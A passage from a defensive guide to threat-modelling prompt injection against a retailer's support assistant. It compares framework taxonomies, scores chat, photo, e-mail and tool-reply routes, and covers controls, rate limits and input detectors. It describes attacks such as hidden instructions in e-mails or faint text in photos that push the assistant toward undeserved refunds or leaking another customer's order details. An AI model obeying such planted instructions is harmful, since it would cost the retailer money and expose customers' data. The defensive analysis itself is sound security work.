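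OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications has a single injection entry. According to Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10*, the 2025 edition formally distinguished direct and indirect sub-classes within it. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) says the current edition widens the entry to cover cross-modal attacks and injections that persist in a system's memory. *OWASP LLM Top 10*, by another vendor, Respan, lists retrieved content, tool output, images and audio among the injection routes. An analyst who copies only the entry's heading into the register omits these sub-classes, attack types and routes.

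MITRE ATLAS lists LLM Prompt Injection as technique AML.T0051. According to *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, direct and indirect injection are separate sub-techniques of it, and Robust Intelligence's *AI Security Risks* numbers the direct form AML.T0051.000.

Cisco's taxonomy is the best support for three separate entries in the threat register. Chang and colleagues list "Direct Prompt Injection", "Indirect Prompt Injection" and "Multi-Modal Injection and Manipulation" side by side as techniques for hijacking a system's goal. The four variants of the multimodal technique are text in images, manipulated images, audio commands and video overlays. Cisco offers the taxonomy as a way to classify threats and choose tests, so companies are not obliged to arrange their registers this way.

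| Text | How it lists prompt injection | Separate entries |
|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 (ETSI) | Absent from the threat modelling provision; the introduction mentions the indirect form | Not required; some coverage implied by the general duty |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Two threats, direct and indirect; an image can be either | Two recommended |
| OWASP Top 10, 2025 | One entry with direct and indirect sub-classes | Two implied |
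| OWASP Top 10, 2026 | One entry that includes images, audio and tool output | Not required; a check of each route implied |
| MITRE ATLAS | One technique with direct and indirect sub-techniques | Two implied |
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | Direct and indirect forms; no separate multimodal entry | Two implied |
| AISVS 1.0 | A checklist without a method for assessing risk | Outside its scope |
| Cisco's taxonomy (Chang and colleagues) | Direct, indirect and multimodal side by side | Three implied |
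| Japan's guideline (March 2026) | A main concern, with filters for input and for retrieved data among the example measures | Not required |

An assessor therefore has no basis for failing a register just for having one injection entry instead of three. The assessor can object if that entry leaves out a route that exists in the system, because the company then hasn't analysed its threats.

### When one entry should become two

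A practical rule is to split an entry whenever one of its columns needs two different answers. A single entry for prompt injection in the assistant would need to be split on almost every column. The attacker may be a customer with an account or a stranger without one. The harm may fall on the retailer, which pays an undeserved refund, or on another customer, whose address leaks. A filter for typed text does not catch text in a photo, and typing attacks into the chat window does not test for attacks that arrive through the mailbox.

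Once an assistant can spend money, a direct injection harms the company that runs it. The OWASP AI Exchange could mislead the retailer on this point, because it says the attack usually affects only the user, who both gives the prompt and receives the output. That is true when a user coaxes a chatbot into swearing.

Using three entries creates a different problem, because "direct" and "indirect" describe the route of an injection while "multimodal" describes its medium. Every picture therefore fits two entries, and the analyst would have to choose between them. If all pictures, from customers and strangers alike, went into the multimodal entry, it would cover two kinds of attacker and two kinds of victim, so it would need splitting by the same rule.

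Giving each way into the model its own entry, and putting the labels in a separate column, solves this. The assistant then has five entries: chat text, chat photos, e-mail text, e-mail images and tool replies.

Threats with the same attacker, control and test share an entry, so the list doesn't need a separate row for every file format or language. JPEG and PNG files, for example, share one. The entry for PDF attachments depends on how the software processes them. If it extracts the text, they belong with e-mail text, and if it turns each page into a picture, they belong with e-mail images.

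Some attacks span more than one row of the register. The OWASP AI Exchange notes that attackers can coordinate instructions across text and other media, and Cisco's taxonomy includes a technique called "Fusion Payload Split". For example, a customer could put half of an instruction in the chat and half in the photo, so that each looks harmless. This doesn't need its own row, because the attacker, victim and owner are the same as for the photo, but the chat and photo do need to be tested together.

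Past correspondence is a better candidate for a sixth entry. The assistant searches it, so instructions in an attacker's e-mail could appear weeks later in the chat of a customer who had no contact with the attacker. The OWASP AI Exchange calls this stored injection. The control has to act on what enters the search index. The retailer could also avoid the threat by keeping unverified e-mail out of the index.

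### Scoring the five entries

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz use the standard risk formula R = L × I, where L is likelihood and I is impact, each rated from 1 to 5, and adapt the ratings to AI. A likelihood of 1 means that the attack needs large resources and no public tools exist for it, as with poisoning a model's weights. A likelihood of 5 means that automated tools exist and the attacker needs little skill, as with direct prompt injection. An impact of 1 is a negligible loss of quality, and an impact of 5 is a catastrophe such as a leak of personal data. Risk scores of 20 or more are critical, 12 to 19 high, 6 to 11 medium, and 5 or less low.

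The scores below assume that the retailer's customers log in before they chat, that ordinary software shows them only their own orders, and that refunds have a cap. They also assume that e-mail needs no login, and that the only check on the sender is an instruction in the system prompt for the model to compare the sender's address with the order. The order tool's reply is assumed to include free-text notes from the courier. The scores describe the assistant before the retailer adds any AI-specific controls.

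| Entry | Attacker | Who suffers | Plausible result | L | I | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat text (direct) | Logged-in customer | Retailer | Undeserved refund, up to the cap | 5 | 3 | 15, high |
| Chat photo (direct, multimodal) | Logged-in customer | Retailer | Undeserved refund, up to the cap | 4 | 3 | 12, high |
| E-mail text (indirect) | Anyone with the support address | Another customer | The assistant mails out that customer's order details | 4 | 5 | 20, critical |
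| E-mail image (indirect, multimodal) | Anyone with the support address | Another customer | The assistant mails out that customer's order details | 3 | 5 | 15, high |
| Tool reply (indirect) | Someone who can write courier notes | The customer who asks about the order | Personal data leaves through a link in the answer | 2 | 5 | 10, medium |

Chat text has the highest likelihood, but e-mail text has the highest score. In the chat, software stops a customer from seeing other people's orders, so a successful injection reaches only the refund tool. In e-mail, only an instruction to the model limits whose orders it reveals, and an injection can override that instruction. The retailer might have missed this difference if it had put both in one entry.

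The image entries score one point lower for likelihood than their text counterparts because the attacker must first find out whether the model reads text in images. That difference is a guess, and the retailer should replace it with a test result as soon as it has one. The tool reply scores 2 for likelihood because the attacker needs access to the courier's system. If the courier lets any recipient type a delivery note online, the score should rise to 4, which would make this entry critical too.

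### What the multiplication hides

Microsoft objects to prioritizing threats by likelihood times impact in systems that run at a massive scale. Something that happens once in a million interactions can occur thousands of times a day in a global service, so a low likelihood is misleading. The company prefers to set priority by impact alone and use likelihood to choose the kind of response. Rare but severe failures may get human review, while frequent ones need automatic controls.

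The argument from scale is weaker for the retailer. At an assumed 2,000 conversations a day, a one-in-a-million event would happen about once every 500 days. But those odds apply to accidents. An attacker doesn't pick inputs at random, and can reuse a message that works and share it with others.

The scale used above can give a serious attack the same score as a trivial fault, regardless of the size of the system. A leak of every customer's data, with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 1, scores 5, the same low score as a harmless glitch that anyone can cause, with an impact of 1 and a likelihood of 5. Both could end up at the bottom of the list. The retailer can keep the multiplication, which is easy to explain to a board, and add a rule that every entry with an impact of 5 gets a written response whatever its score.

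Likelihood is also the harder number to defend. OWASP lists factors for estimating it, including the attacker's access, skills, motive and risk of getting caught, the number of potential attackers, and data on past incidents. For prompt injection, most of these factors suggest a higher likelihood than the incident data does, because Infosecurity Magazine reported that recorded incidents are relatively few. A low public count shouldn't lower the chat entry's score to 1 or 2 when any customer can try the attack for free. The retailer's own logs of attempts will be better evidence after a few months.

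### Giving each entry a control, an owner and a test

The OWASP AI Exchange arranges the defences against prompt injection in seven layers and considers none of them sufficient alone. The first two try to stop the injection, by training and instructing the model and by filtering what goes in and out. The other five assume that an injection has succeeded and limit the damage:

- a person approves selected actions;
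- software watches for suspicious activity;
- the assistant gets only the rights of the user it serves;
- those rights shrink further to what the task needs;
- the assistant receives each right only at the moment it needs it.

In the threat register, the main control for each serious threat should therefore still work when the model does what the attacker wants. Filters can supplement that control.

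| Entry | Main control | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat text | Software checks each refund against the order, the delivery status and the cap | Payments manager | Type attacks into the chat and count refunds that break the rules |
| Chat photo | A separate model without tools reduces the photo to "damaged", "undamaged" or "unclear" | Chat product manager | Upload photos with clear and faint lettering, alone and with matching chat text |
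| E-mail text | Software sends order details only to the address on that order; e-mail cannot trigger refunds | Mailbox manager | Send e-mails from test accounts that ask for other people's orders |
| E-mail image | Staff view the images; the model never receives them | Mailbox manager | Check that no image reaches the model, including images inside PDFs |
| Tool reply | The model receives only fixed fields such as date and status; the chat window loads no outside images | Head of order systems | Plant notes in a copy of the courier's data |

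The control for photos addresses a scenario in the OWASP AI Exchange in which one model describes a picture, the description includes instructions hidden in the picture, and a second model trusts the description. If software accepts only three possible words from the first model, the hidden instructions cannot reach the second. Evasion, such as an edited photo of an intact mug, still needs a separate entry in the register.

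Tool replies also need checks beyond a search for suspicious sentences. The OWASP AI Exchange treats altered fields in structured messages as a separate threat from indirect injection, since a reply can contain a false order number in a valid format without containing any instructions.

Withholding e-mailed images from the model is risk avoidance, one of four treatments that OWASP lists along with mitigation, transfer and acceptance. It takes staff time, which may be too expensive for a shop that receives thousands of pictures a day. ETSI lets operators consider a control's cost in line with their risk tolerance. If the retailer later lets the model read the images, the entry needs a new control and score, and the reason for the change belongs in the register.

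The OWASP AI Exchange warns that people tire of approving actions when nearly all of them are harmless. Under ETSI's standard, a company that relies on human oversight as a control "shall" also build, verify and maintain technical measures that make the oversight work. For refunds above a set amount, the approval screen should show the employee the original photo and order, not only the model's summary, because a successful injection can put the attacker's claims into that summary.

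The owner should be someone in a specific job. ETSI assigns duties to developers and system operators, but the retailer is both, so nobody can tell from those labels who has to act. For parts that a supplier runs, OWASP advises the retailer to agree with the supplier on who is responsible for what, then obtain assurance that the supplier is doing its part. If the supplier won't explain how it handles a threat, the retailer can accept the risk, add its own control or go without the supplier.

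Merging the entries would undo most of this. Suppose the retailer had one row called "prompt injection" with a score of 20, owned by the chat product manager. The manager installs a text filter, a tester types fifty attacks into the chat, and nearly all of them fail. The manager then lowers the likelihood from 4 to 2, and the score drops to 10. The register now shows a medium risk with a tested control, but the mailbox, where the critical score came from, is as exposed as before, and nobody is assigned to fix it.

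### How far a control lowers the score

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested their method on a chatbot that resembles the retailer's. The chatbot answered questions about a fictional company's products and took in customers' e-mails. It used Llama-3-8b, a small model that Meta released in 2024. The researchers wrote 50 attack prompts, ten in each of five categories, and ran each prompt three times. They counted an attack as successful if the model left its permitted scope, revealed its system prompt or produced prohibited content. Two reviewers classified the answers and settled disagreements by consensus.

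The two then added defences, stripping markup from retrieved documents and changing the system prompt so that markers enclosed the text of each retrieved e-mail. The attack success rate fell from 80 to 15 percent.

| Category | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak | 70 | 10 |
| Payload splitting (an instruction in several pieces) | 90 | 20 |
| Context manipulation | 80 | 15 |
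| Role-play escalation | 85 | 20 |
| Indirect injection through documents | 75 | 10 |
| Overall | 80 | 15 |

The large fall of 65 points is some evidence that low-effort measures are worth taking on a system with no defences. It is weak evidence for the 15 percent figure. The test covered one small model in one sandbox. Ten prompts run three times each give 30 runs per category, but 85, 75 and 15 percent of 30 are not whole numbers. Rounding to the nearest five points would explain this, but the paper doesn't mention it.

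The fall in direct jailbreaks from 70 to 10 percent is also puzzling, because both defences act on retrieved content. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, marking off untrusted data does not address direct injection. The new system prompt may have helped in some other way, or the direct prompts may have reached the model by the same path as the e-mails. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz added both defences at once, so their results can't show which one caused the fall. They also don't describe an attacker who saw the new markers and adapted to them.

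The retailer lowered the likelihood from 4 to 2 after the second test, which cut the risk score from 20 to 10. Its own scale doesn't support that change very well, because the scale defines likelihood by the tools and skill an attack requires, and attackers can still get the same tools. A 15 percent success rate is also less reassuring when attempts take little effort. If each attempt had an independent 15 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 80 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why the retailer shouldn't convert a success rate directly into a likelihood score.

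Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that their scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement and that analysts may disagree. The retailer can reduce this problem by having two people score each entry separately and record the reason for any gap of two points or more.

### What is known about images

The STRIDE-AI test provides little evidence about the two image entries, because the method does not yet cover multimodal attacks. If the register applied the test's 15 percent figure to photos, it would include a result that nobody measured.

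A different figure is likely. The OWASP AI Exchange describes two kinds of image attack that need different defences. In one, a user of a helpdesk assistant uploads a screenshot with small or faint text containing an instruction to reveal a secret key. Text-extraction software may find it. In the other, the attacker adjusts the pixels of an ordinary product photo until the model responds as if it had received an instruction. The photo contains no words, so text extraction finds nothing. The retailer should test for both, although the second takes far more skill and most refund cheats will not try it.

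These are scenarios, not measurements, so they justify separate entries but don't show the retailer how likely either attack is. The OWASP AI Exchange also warns that detector accuracy varies between languages and between media. Chang and colleagues similarly note that a text classifier may catch harmful content in a message, but finding it in a picture requires computer vision. A filter's score on typed attacks therefore doesn't show how well it detects attacks in photos.

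The register's controls allow for that uncertainty. If the model that reads a photo has no tools and can return only one of three words, the retailer doesn't need to know precisely how often hidden lettering changes the model's answer. The retailer still needs to know how often "damaged" is wrong, because that answer can lead to a refund.

### When to review the register

ETSI defines threat modelling as part of design and development, but under one of its provisions, developers and operators "shall" repeat the process to address risks from any new or updated setting, at any stage of the system's life. Even a small change can require this. If the retailer switches on a feature that lets the model open links in e-mails, any page on the web becomes a new route into the system.

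The register should name the events that reopen an entry:

- a new tool, data source or type of input;
- a change to the system prompt, the refund cap or a tool's permissions;
- a new version of the model, which ETSI says developers "should" treat as grounds for fresh security tests if the update is major;
- an attack on the assistant or a published attack on a similar one;
- a fixed date, in case none of these happens.

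The photo entry needs particular attention when the model version changes. The old model may have been unable to read faint lettering. A successor with better vision would read it and might follow it, which could raise the likelihood from 4 to 5 even if the attacker changes nothing.

ETSI also has a rule for threats that developers cannot resolve, which must include prompt injection. Developers "shall" tell the system operator, who "shall" tell users. The notice "should" describe the risks in detail, with their possible effects and recommended actions. Some of the retailer's users are potential attackers, so the notice to customers need not explain which route is weakest. It can state that the assistant makes mistakes and that the shop never asks for card details by e-mail, and explain where to report a message that looks wrong. Those reports should go to the mailbox manager, who can use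 them to revise the scores for the two e-mail entries.

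## Limiting access to model endpoints

Most attacks on a language model work only some of the time, so an attacker who fails will usually try again. Limits at the AI-facing endpoint determine who can try, how often, and how much each attempt can cost the retailer. These limits greatly slow some attacks in the threat register but barely affect others.

### What the texts ask for

Two provisions of ETSI's standard apply to APIs (application programming interfaces), which let one program send requests to another. Developers and system operators "shall" evaluate their access control and identify appropriate measures to secure their APIs, models and data. A developer who offers an API to external customers or collaborators "shall" also apply controls that mitigate attacks through it. The standard gives rate limiting only as an example, so an assessor can't fail a company just for lacking it, but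 the company would still need another control against callers who send thousands of queries.

It is safer to assume that the second provision applies, even if the retailer considers its product a chat window and not an API. The chat window sends each message to an address on the retailer's server, and anyone who finds that address can write a script that sends messages there too.

The OWASP AI Exchange calls rate limiting a primary control against many input threats, mainly because it slows the experimentation behind many attacks. Protection from overload is an extra benefit. The guide notes that ISO 27002, the usual catalogue of information security controls, has no equivalent, so a company that has done well in conventional audits may never have had to show an auditor its rate limits.

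OWASP's AISVS has no separate chapter on endpoints, so the reviewer has to draw on several others, mainly those on access control, input validation, infrastructure and monitoring.

AIUC-1's control B004 covers "probing or scraping", which includes the automated collection of a model's answers. The copy on myctrl.tools divides the control into four parts. The company distinguishes heavy legitimate use from hostile use, restricts queries, commissions an outside penetration test that includes distributed attacks, and tracks each weakness until the fix is live. Restrictions can include per-user quotas and higher prices for heavy use.

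HITRUST more specifically requires limits on both the total number of calls a user can make to the model in a given period and the rate of those calls. It lists the two as separate items to evaluate, so a company that limits only calls per minute should expect a question about the total.

OWASP's 2026 list for LLM applications ranks "unbounded consumption" sixth, up from tenth. According to Invicti, the new entry focuses on cost asymmetry, where requests are cheap to send but expensive to answer, and on the resources that reasoning models use. An SC Media article on the earlier entry lists limits on query size and complexity, rate limits and quotas among the safeguards. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) still describes research on the subject as an emerging area.

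ETSI, HITRUST and AIUC-1 all leave the actual numbers to the company, which has to work them out from its own traffic and threats.

### Identifying the caller

Per-caller limits work only if the software can tell callers apart. Authentication identifies the caller, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends enforcing access control at several layers, such as the gateway, the application and the model endpoint, so that a single failure doesn't expose the model.

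The assistant needs authentication in two places. The customer logs in to the shop, and the shop's server identifies itself to the model's supplier with an API key, a secret string of characters. That key has to stay on the server. If a developer put it in the web page's code, any visitor could copy it and use the model at the shop's expense.

RAND, an American research organisation, recommends giving each application its own token, with only the privileges it needs. If the assistant, a test script and a marketing tool all share one token, the supplier can't tell from its logs which of them sent a request. The retailer also can't revoke a stolen token without stopping all three.

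Even with a separate key for the assistant, the supplier sees all the retailer's customers as one caller. An attacker could use up the retailer's whole allowance, and everyone else would get an error message. The supplier's rate limit therefore can't replace the retailer's own limit per customer.

Authorisation can make the limits harder to evade. Suppose any user can ask about opening hours, but only users whose accounts have a delivered order can request a refund. An attacker who wants ten accounts for refund fraud then has to place ten orders. Separate authorisation between the model and its tools determines what the model may do with the refund tool.

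A login check at the start of a session may not be enough. Vercel's *Protecting against token theft* describes people who use someone else's paid model access and resell it. Any internet-facing endpoint that gives callers meaningful control over the prompt is a target, including a support chat. Vercel recommends checking every request, because a single check per session can let thousands of stolen calls through. The company sells a product that does this, but its reasoning is sound, because an attacker can log in by hand, pass whatever test the page presents, and then let a script use the session.

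If the retailer let people chat without logging in, it would need some other way to recognise them. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests using an IP address or a device fingerprint as an approximation. Avalanche's *Security & Limits*, the documentation for a blockchain platform's AI endpoints, describes a limit of 60 requests a minute per client. The service identifies each client by IP address or by origin, the website that a browser reports as the source of a request. Both are weak evidence of identity. A whole office can share one IP address, an attacker can rent hundreds, and a program outside a browser can omit the origin.

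### What to limit

Size limits come first because the software can check them before the model runs. The retailer can cap the length of a message, the number and dimensions of photos, and the number of pages in an attachment. It can also cap the length of each answer and the number of times the model may run before replying.

The most familiar limits cap the number of requests, but that number is a poor measure of cost. Prediction Guard's *AI rate limiting* compares a ten-word message with a request that carries 12,000 tokens of retrieved text and a 500-token system prompt, each of which counts as one request. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the short message would normally carry the system prompt too. With the prompt included in both, the second request has about 24 times as many input tokens as the first.

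The gap in cost between requests becomes much larger when the model runs in a loop. Suppose an output token costs five times as much as an input token. A simple question uses 600 input tokens and 40 output tokens, which together cost as much as 800 input tokens. Another request makes the model run 20 times, with 30,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens on each run. That request costs as much as 800,000 input tokens, a thousand times the cost of the simple question.

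At an assumed price of $2 per million input tokens, the simple question costs 0.16 cents and the long one $1.60. A caller who sends 60 requests a minute for a day would cost the retailer about $138 with simple questions and about $138,000 with long ones, although the rate limit would apply equally to both.

Engineers call this kind of attack "denial of wallet". Palo Alto Networks points out that where companies pay by consumption, an attacker can run up a damaging bill without making the service unavailable. Cloud systems that add capacity automatically can hide the abuse until spending passes a set threshold. RAND accordingly has one control for the number of requests from each source and another for the resources each user or request consumes.

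Concurrency, the number of requests in progress at once, needs its own limit. If a caller starts 60 requests a minute and each takes two minutes, 120 of them will be running at the same time. That could slow the service for everyone even though the caller never exceeds the rate limit.

The retailer might begin with the following settings. The numbers are illustrative, and the retailer should replace them once it has data on how customers use the assistant.

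| Limit | Starting value | What it restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2,000 characters and three photos per message | Oversized inputs |
| Work per message | Six model runs, 800 output tokens each | Loops and very long answers |
| Requests | 100 per account per day | Repeated attempts |
| Model tokens | 300,000 per account per day | Expensive requests |
| Concurrency | Two requests at once per account | One customer slowing down the others |
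| Cost | A daily budget for chat and another for e-mail | The total bill |

A customer whose messages use 3,000 tokens each would reach the daily request and token limits at the same time. Someone who triggers long loops would reach the token limit much sooner.

The last row involves a trade-off. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends an overall cap across all callers, because attackers can spread their requests over many accounts. But if the assistant shuts down when the budget runs out, an attacker can force a shutdown by using up the budget. Separate budgets for e-mail and chat at least prevent a flood of e-mails from shutting down the chat. An alert at half the budget would give staff time to act, and if the budget still runs out, the assistant can offer a contact form instead of an error.

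### The token bucket

The simplest way to enforce a daily limit is to count requests and reset the count at midnight. With a limit of 100, a caller can then send 100 requests just before midnight and another 100 just after. A token bucket avoids this doubling by restoring the allowance gradually. Its "tokens" are permits, which the steps below call credits to avoid confusion with the tokens a model reads and writes.

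1. Each account has a bucket that holds at most 30 credits and starts full.
2. When a request arrives, the software calculates how many credits the account has earned since the last one, at one credit every 20 minutes. It adds them, up to the maximum of 30.
3. If the bucket contains at least one credit, the software removes one and lets the request through.
4. If the bucket doesn't contain a full credit, the software rejects the request and reports how long the caller must wait. Avalanche's endpoints do this with the web's status code 429 and a "Retry-After" header.

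Over any period, a caller can send at most the capacity of the bucket plus the credits earned in that time. Over a day, the limit is 30 + 72 = 102 requests. A customer with a broken mug can send the assistant 30 messages in quick succession, which is plenty for one conversation, while a script that sends requests continuously soon uses up its credits and slows to three requests an hour.

The same method can limit model tokens or spending if each request uses a different number of credits. Because the length of an answer isn't known in advance, the software can reserve enough for the longest permitted answer and return the remainder afterwards. For a run with 6,000 input tokens and an answer of at most 1,000, it would reserve 7,000. If the answer used only 200, it would return 800.

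A request that needs more credits than a full bucket holds can never succeed, so the software should reject it as too large instead of returning a message to wait. The retailer also has to decide what happens when credits run out partway through a task. For example, it could let a refund already in progress finish, or pass it to staff.

All the servers that handle chat need to share one count of each caller's credits. If four servers each kept a separate count, a caller could send up to 408 requests a day instead of 102. The software must also check for and remove a credit in a single step, or two simultaneous requests could both use the last one.

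### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If an attack works once in 200 attempts (*p* = 0.5 percent), an attacker has a 39 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 99 percent chance in 1,000, even though that success rate would look excellent in a test report.

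| Limit per account | Accounts | Attempts in one day | Chance of at least one success that day | Time to make 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 a minute | 1 | 86,400 | Almost 100% | About 17 minutes |
| 60 a minute | 10 | 864,000 | Almost 100% | Under 2 minutes |
| 100 a day | 1 | 100 | 39% | 10 days |
| 100 a day | 10 | 1,000 | 99% | 1 day |

A limit of 60 requests a minute helps protect servers but does almost nothing to prevent this attack. A limit of 100 requests a day helps substantially, but an attacker with one account still has a 97 percent chance of succeeding within a week, and using ten accounts removes most of the benefit.

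The limit mainly slows an attacker down, which helps little unless someone uses the extra time to look for the attacker. The OWASP AI Exchange says that a breach of the limit must trigger logging and potentially an incident response. An attacker who sends 99 messages a day never breaches it, so the retailer should also look at accounts that come close to the limit day after day.

Reducing *p* helps about as much as reducing *n*. If another control cut the success rate from 0.5 to 0.05 percent, an attacker would need about 1,000 attempts for the same 39 percent chance. Request limits therefore complement controls that make each attempt less likely to work.

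The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and when they aren't, it can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose that one in 200 phrasings of an attack always works and the other 199 never do. The average success rate is still 0.5 percent. An attacker who picks one phrasing at random and sends it 1,000 times has only a 0.5 percent chance of success, while one who tries each phrasing once is certain to succeed.

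Attackers also learn what to claim next from refusals that mention the refund rules, so the tenth attempt may be more likely to work than the first. Anyone who copies a message that worked may need only one attempt. However, the retailer may notice the attempts and close the account. The formula's result is therefore not a forecast, but it is a useful reason to distrust a low success rate.

### What limits do against model extraction

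Rate limits work best against attacks that need many queries, such as model extraction and several related attacks. In an example from the OWASP AI Exchange, an attack that needs 10,000 interactions takes about 167 hours, or seven days, at one interaction a minute. The guide also gives rough query volumes for different attacks. The table converts these into the time each attack would take from a single account, using a specific number where the guide gives only an order of magnitude.

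| Attack | Queries needed | At 60 a minute | At 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion or model inversion without knowledge of the model | Thousands (here 5,000) | 83 minutes | 50 days |
| Prompt injection with specially written inputs | Dozens to hundreds (here 200) | Just over 3 minutes | 2 days |
| Adversarial patch, a small local change to an input | Tens (here 50) | Under a minute | Within a day |
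| Membership inference about one known person | As few as one | Immediate | Immediate |
| Transfer attack, which the attacker develops on a similar model | None on the target | No delay | No delay |

These query volumes are approximate and vary with the model and the attacker's skill. An attacker who knows the model fully typically needs about a tenth as many queries for evasion or inversion. The guide gives no fixed number for copying a model's behaviour by collecting its answers, because the volume grows with the variety of inputs the model handles. A narrow classifier is therefore much easier to copy than a general language model.

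Carlini and colleagues extracted a layer from each of two older OpenAI models for less than 20 dollars in queries. A spending cap set to protect a company from a huge bill would not have stopped them. Their method relied on the token probabilities available through the API, and OpenAI and Google responded by changing what their APIs allowed.

The amount of information in each response therefore matters, as well as how often the endpoint responds. ETSI says developers "should" check that outputs don't let users reverse engineer non-public aspects of a model, and AIUC-1 has a separate control (B009 in LatticeFlow's list) on outputs that expose too much. The retailer's chat window needs to return only text and the occasional link.

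Someone who wants to copy the model behind this assistant would probably do better to open an account with the supplier. The retailer's own secrets are the system prompt and the documents the assistant can search. An attacker may need only a few queries to extract the prompt, so no practical daily query limit would protect it. The prompt shouldn't contain anything that would cause harm if a customer read it, such as a password or an unpublished refund threshold.

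The pattern of queries can help detect model extraction when the number of queries doesn't. The OWASP AI Exchange notes that inputs may indicate extraction if they look very random, very uniform or spread across everything a model can handle. Real customers mostly ask about their own parcels, so someone who asks about every product category in alphabetical order deserves a closer look, even at 50 messages a day.

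### One planted message

Rate limits barely affect indirect prompt injection. The OWASP AI Exchange lists low-frequency and single-try attacks among those that rate limiting does not affect. A stranger who e-mails instructions to the support address needs only one message to get through, and any limit that lets customers write at all allows one message. Per-sender limits slow a stranger who tries hundreds of variants, but new e-mail addresses are easy to get.

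A daily limit is less effective against instructions hidden in stored content, because other people's conversations trigger the attempts. Suppose the attacker's e-mail enters the index of past correspondence, and the assistant's search retrieves it in 1,000 conversations about late parcels. If the hidden instructions work 0.5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success is again 99 percent. The attacker has sent only one message, each of the 1,000 customers has stayed within the daily limit, and the logs show only the accounts of innocent customers.

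Authentication doesn't solve this either, because the request comes from a real customer with a valid session. Protection depends on the controls already chosen for the mailbox and the search index. Endpoint limits on e-mail are still worthwhile because they stop someone from running up the bill with huge attachments.

### Signs that the limits are failing

A configured limit may not work as intended, and a weak test won't reveal that. LatticeFlow AI's *Rate Limiting* describes a test that sends a burst of requests and gives full marks if the endpoint rejects at least one. This is a sensible way to detect a missing limit, but an endpoint that let through 999 of 1,000 requests would still pass. An attacker with a 0.5 percent chance of success per request would almost certainly succeed within those 999. A better test counts how many requests get through in a minute and in a day, from one account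 and then from ten. AIUC-1's penetration test comes closer to this because it includes distributed attacks.

Many new accounts in the logs that share a delivery address, a payment card or the same wording suggest that one person is using them to exceed the limit for a single account. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends making accounts harder to create, for example with multifactor authentication or identity checks. The retailer can also apply one limit to the group of accounts. Requests on the supplier's bill that don't appear in the retailer's logs suggest a stolen or shared key.

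Limits can also be too strict. At the 2,000 conversations a day assumed earlier, a limit that interrupts 0.5 percent of them turns away ten people daily. Many of them will probably be customers whose orders have gone badly wrong, because those customers send the most messages. A courier strike could push hundreds of them over the limit in one afternoon.

The retailer should therefore record who reaches each limit and review a sample of the conversations. If most belong to customers with real orders and complaints, the limit is too low or the assistant is failing to answer them. A higher limit for accounts with a long purchase history would help, but it would also make those accounts more valuable to steal. The message announcing the limit should offer a way to reach a person, because a customer with a crushed parcel still needs an answer.

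## Detecting malicious input with confidence scores

Rate limits restrict the number of requests without examining their content, so they do little about a single e-mail planted by an attacker. A detector is software that examines the content of an input before the model can act on it. Many detectors give each input a confidence score, a number indicating how likely it is to be malicious. The operator chooses a threshold, the score at which the system stops treating the input as normal.

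### What the texts ask for

Several frameworks expect a company to detect malicious input. Whether they also expect scores, or a particular detection rate, is a separate matter.

AIUC-1 has two relevant controls. B002 covers monitoring, which CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* summarises as capabilities "to detect and respond to adversarial inputs and prompt injection attempts". B005 covers filtering input before it reaches the model. The copy of B005 in myctrl.tools' *Implement real-time input filtering* marks the control as optional, so a buyer shouldn't assume that every certified agent has an input filter. The core of B005 is integrating automated moderation tools, and confidence thresholds appear only as an example and in the list of typical evidence. An unofficial summary, AIUC-1's *Security*, shortens this to "Moderation API integration with confidence thresholds per risk category",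 which makes the example look like a requirement.

The copy on myctrl.tools sets no minimum detection rate. It treats logs of flagged prompts and reviews of the filter's errors as supplemental, so a company could have a filter without knowing how much it misses. Moderation tools are also an odd choice against prompt injection because they typically look for content such as threats or hate speech. They could miss a polite request to refund an order without checking it.

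FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, uses firmer language in its catalogue of cloud controls. Systems must validate untrusted input and must block or sanitise any prompt injection they detect. But the rule sets no score or rate that the detector must meet. Because the duty to block begins only when the detector raises an alert, a company with a poor detector would have to block very little.

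HITRUST requires organizations to monitor the model's inputs and outputs at least monthly, to look for signs of attack and confirm that the filters work as expected. An assessor evaluates inputs and outputs separately. A month is a long interval for an assistant that pays refunds, because a filter that failed the day after a check could stay broken for four weeks. RAND recommends continuous monitoring for unusual inputs and outputs, which suits the retailer better.

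Guardrails are optional in the guideline from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, so it doesn't require a particular rate. *プロンプトインジェクションの対策* (2025), a presentation by the security company Mitsui Bussan Secure Directions available on the ministry's website, recommends blocklists and guardrail detection for input. It also warns that these measures become outdated and need continual review.

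OWASP puts input validation in chapter 2 of AISVS and monitoring in chapter 12. According to *The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026), a commentary on the earlier 14-chapter draft, requirement 2.1.1 called for a detection ruleset or a classifier to screen input. A ruleset can return only "match" or "no match", so a company could have met that requirement without any scores. Another draft requirement, at Level 3, included threat scores in the log entry for an image or audio file that failed validation. A supplier who offers such logs as evidence for AISVS 1.0 should identify the matching requirement in the stable release.

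### From a message to a score

Suppose a customer uploads a photo of a mug with the words "staff have already approved this refund" in pale grey letters in one corner of the image. A detector might handle the upload as follows.

1. The software reads the first bytes of the file to check that it really is an image, because anyone can give a file a name that ends in ".jpg".
2. It normalises the typed message. Attackers can swap letters for look-alikes from other alphabets, put invisible characters between them or encode a whole sentence. Normalisation reverses the tricks it recognises.
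3. It extracts any text from the photo. If the endpoint accepted audio, it would transcribe the speech too.
4. A classifier, usually a model that developers have trained on examples of attacks and ordinary messages, reads the message, the extracted text and the last few turns of the chat together. It produces a raw score.
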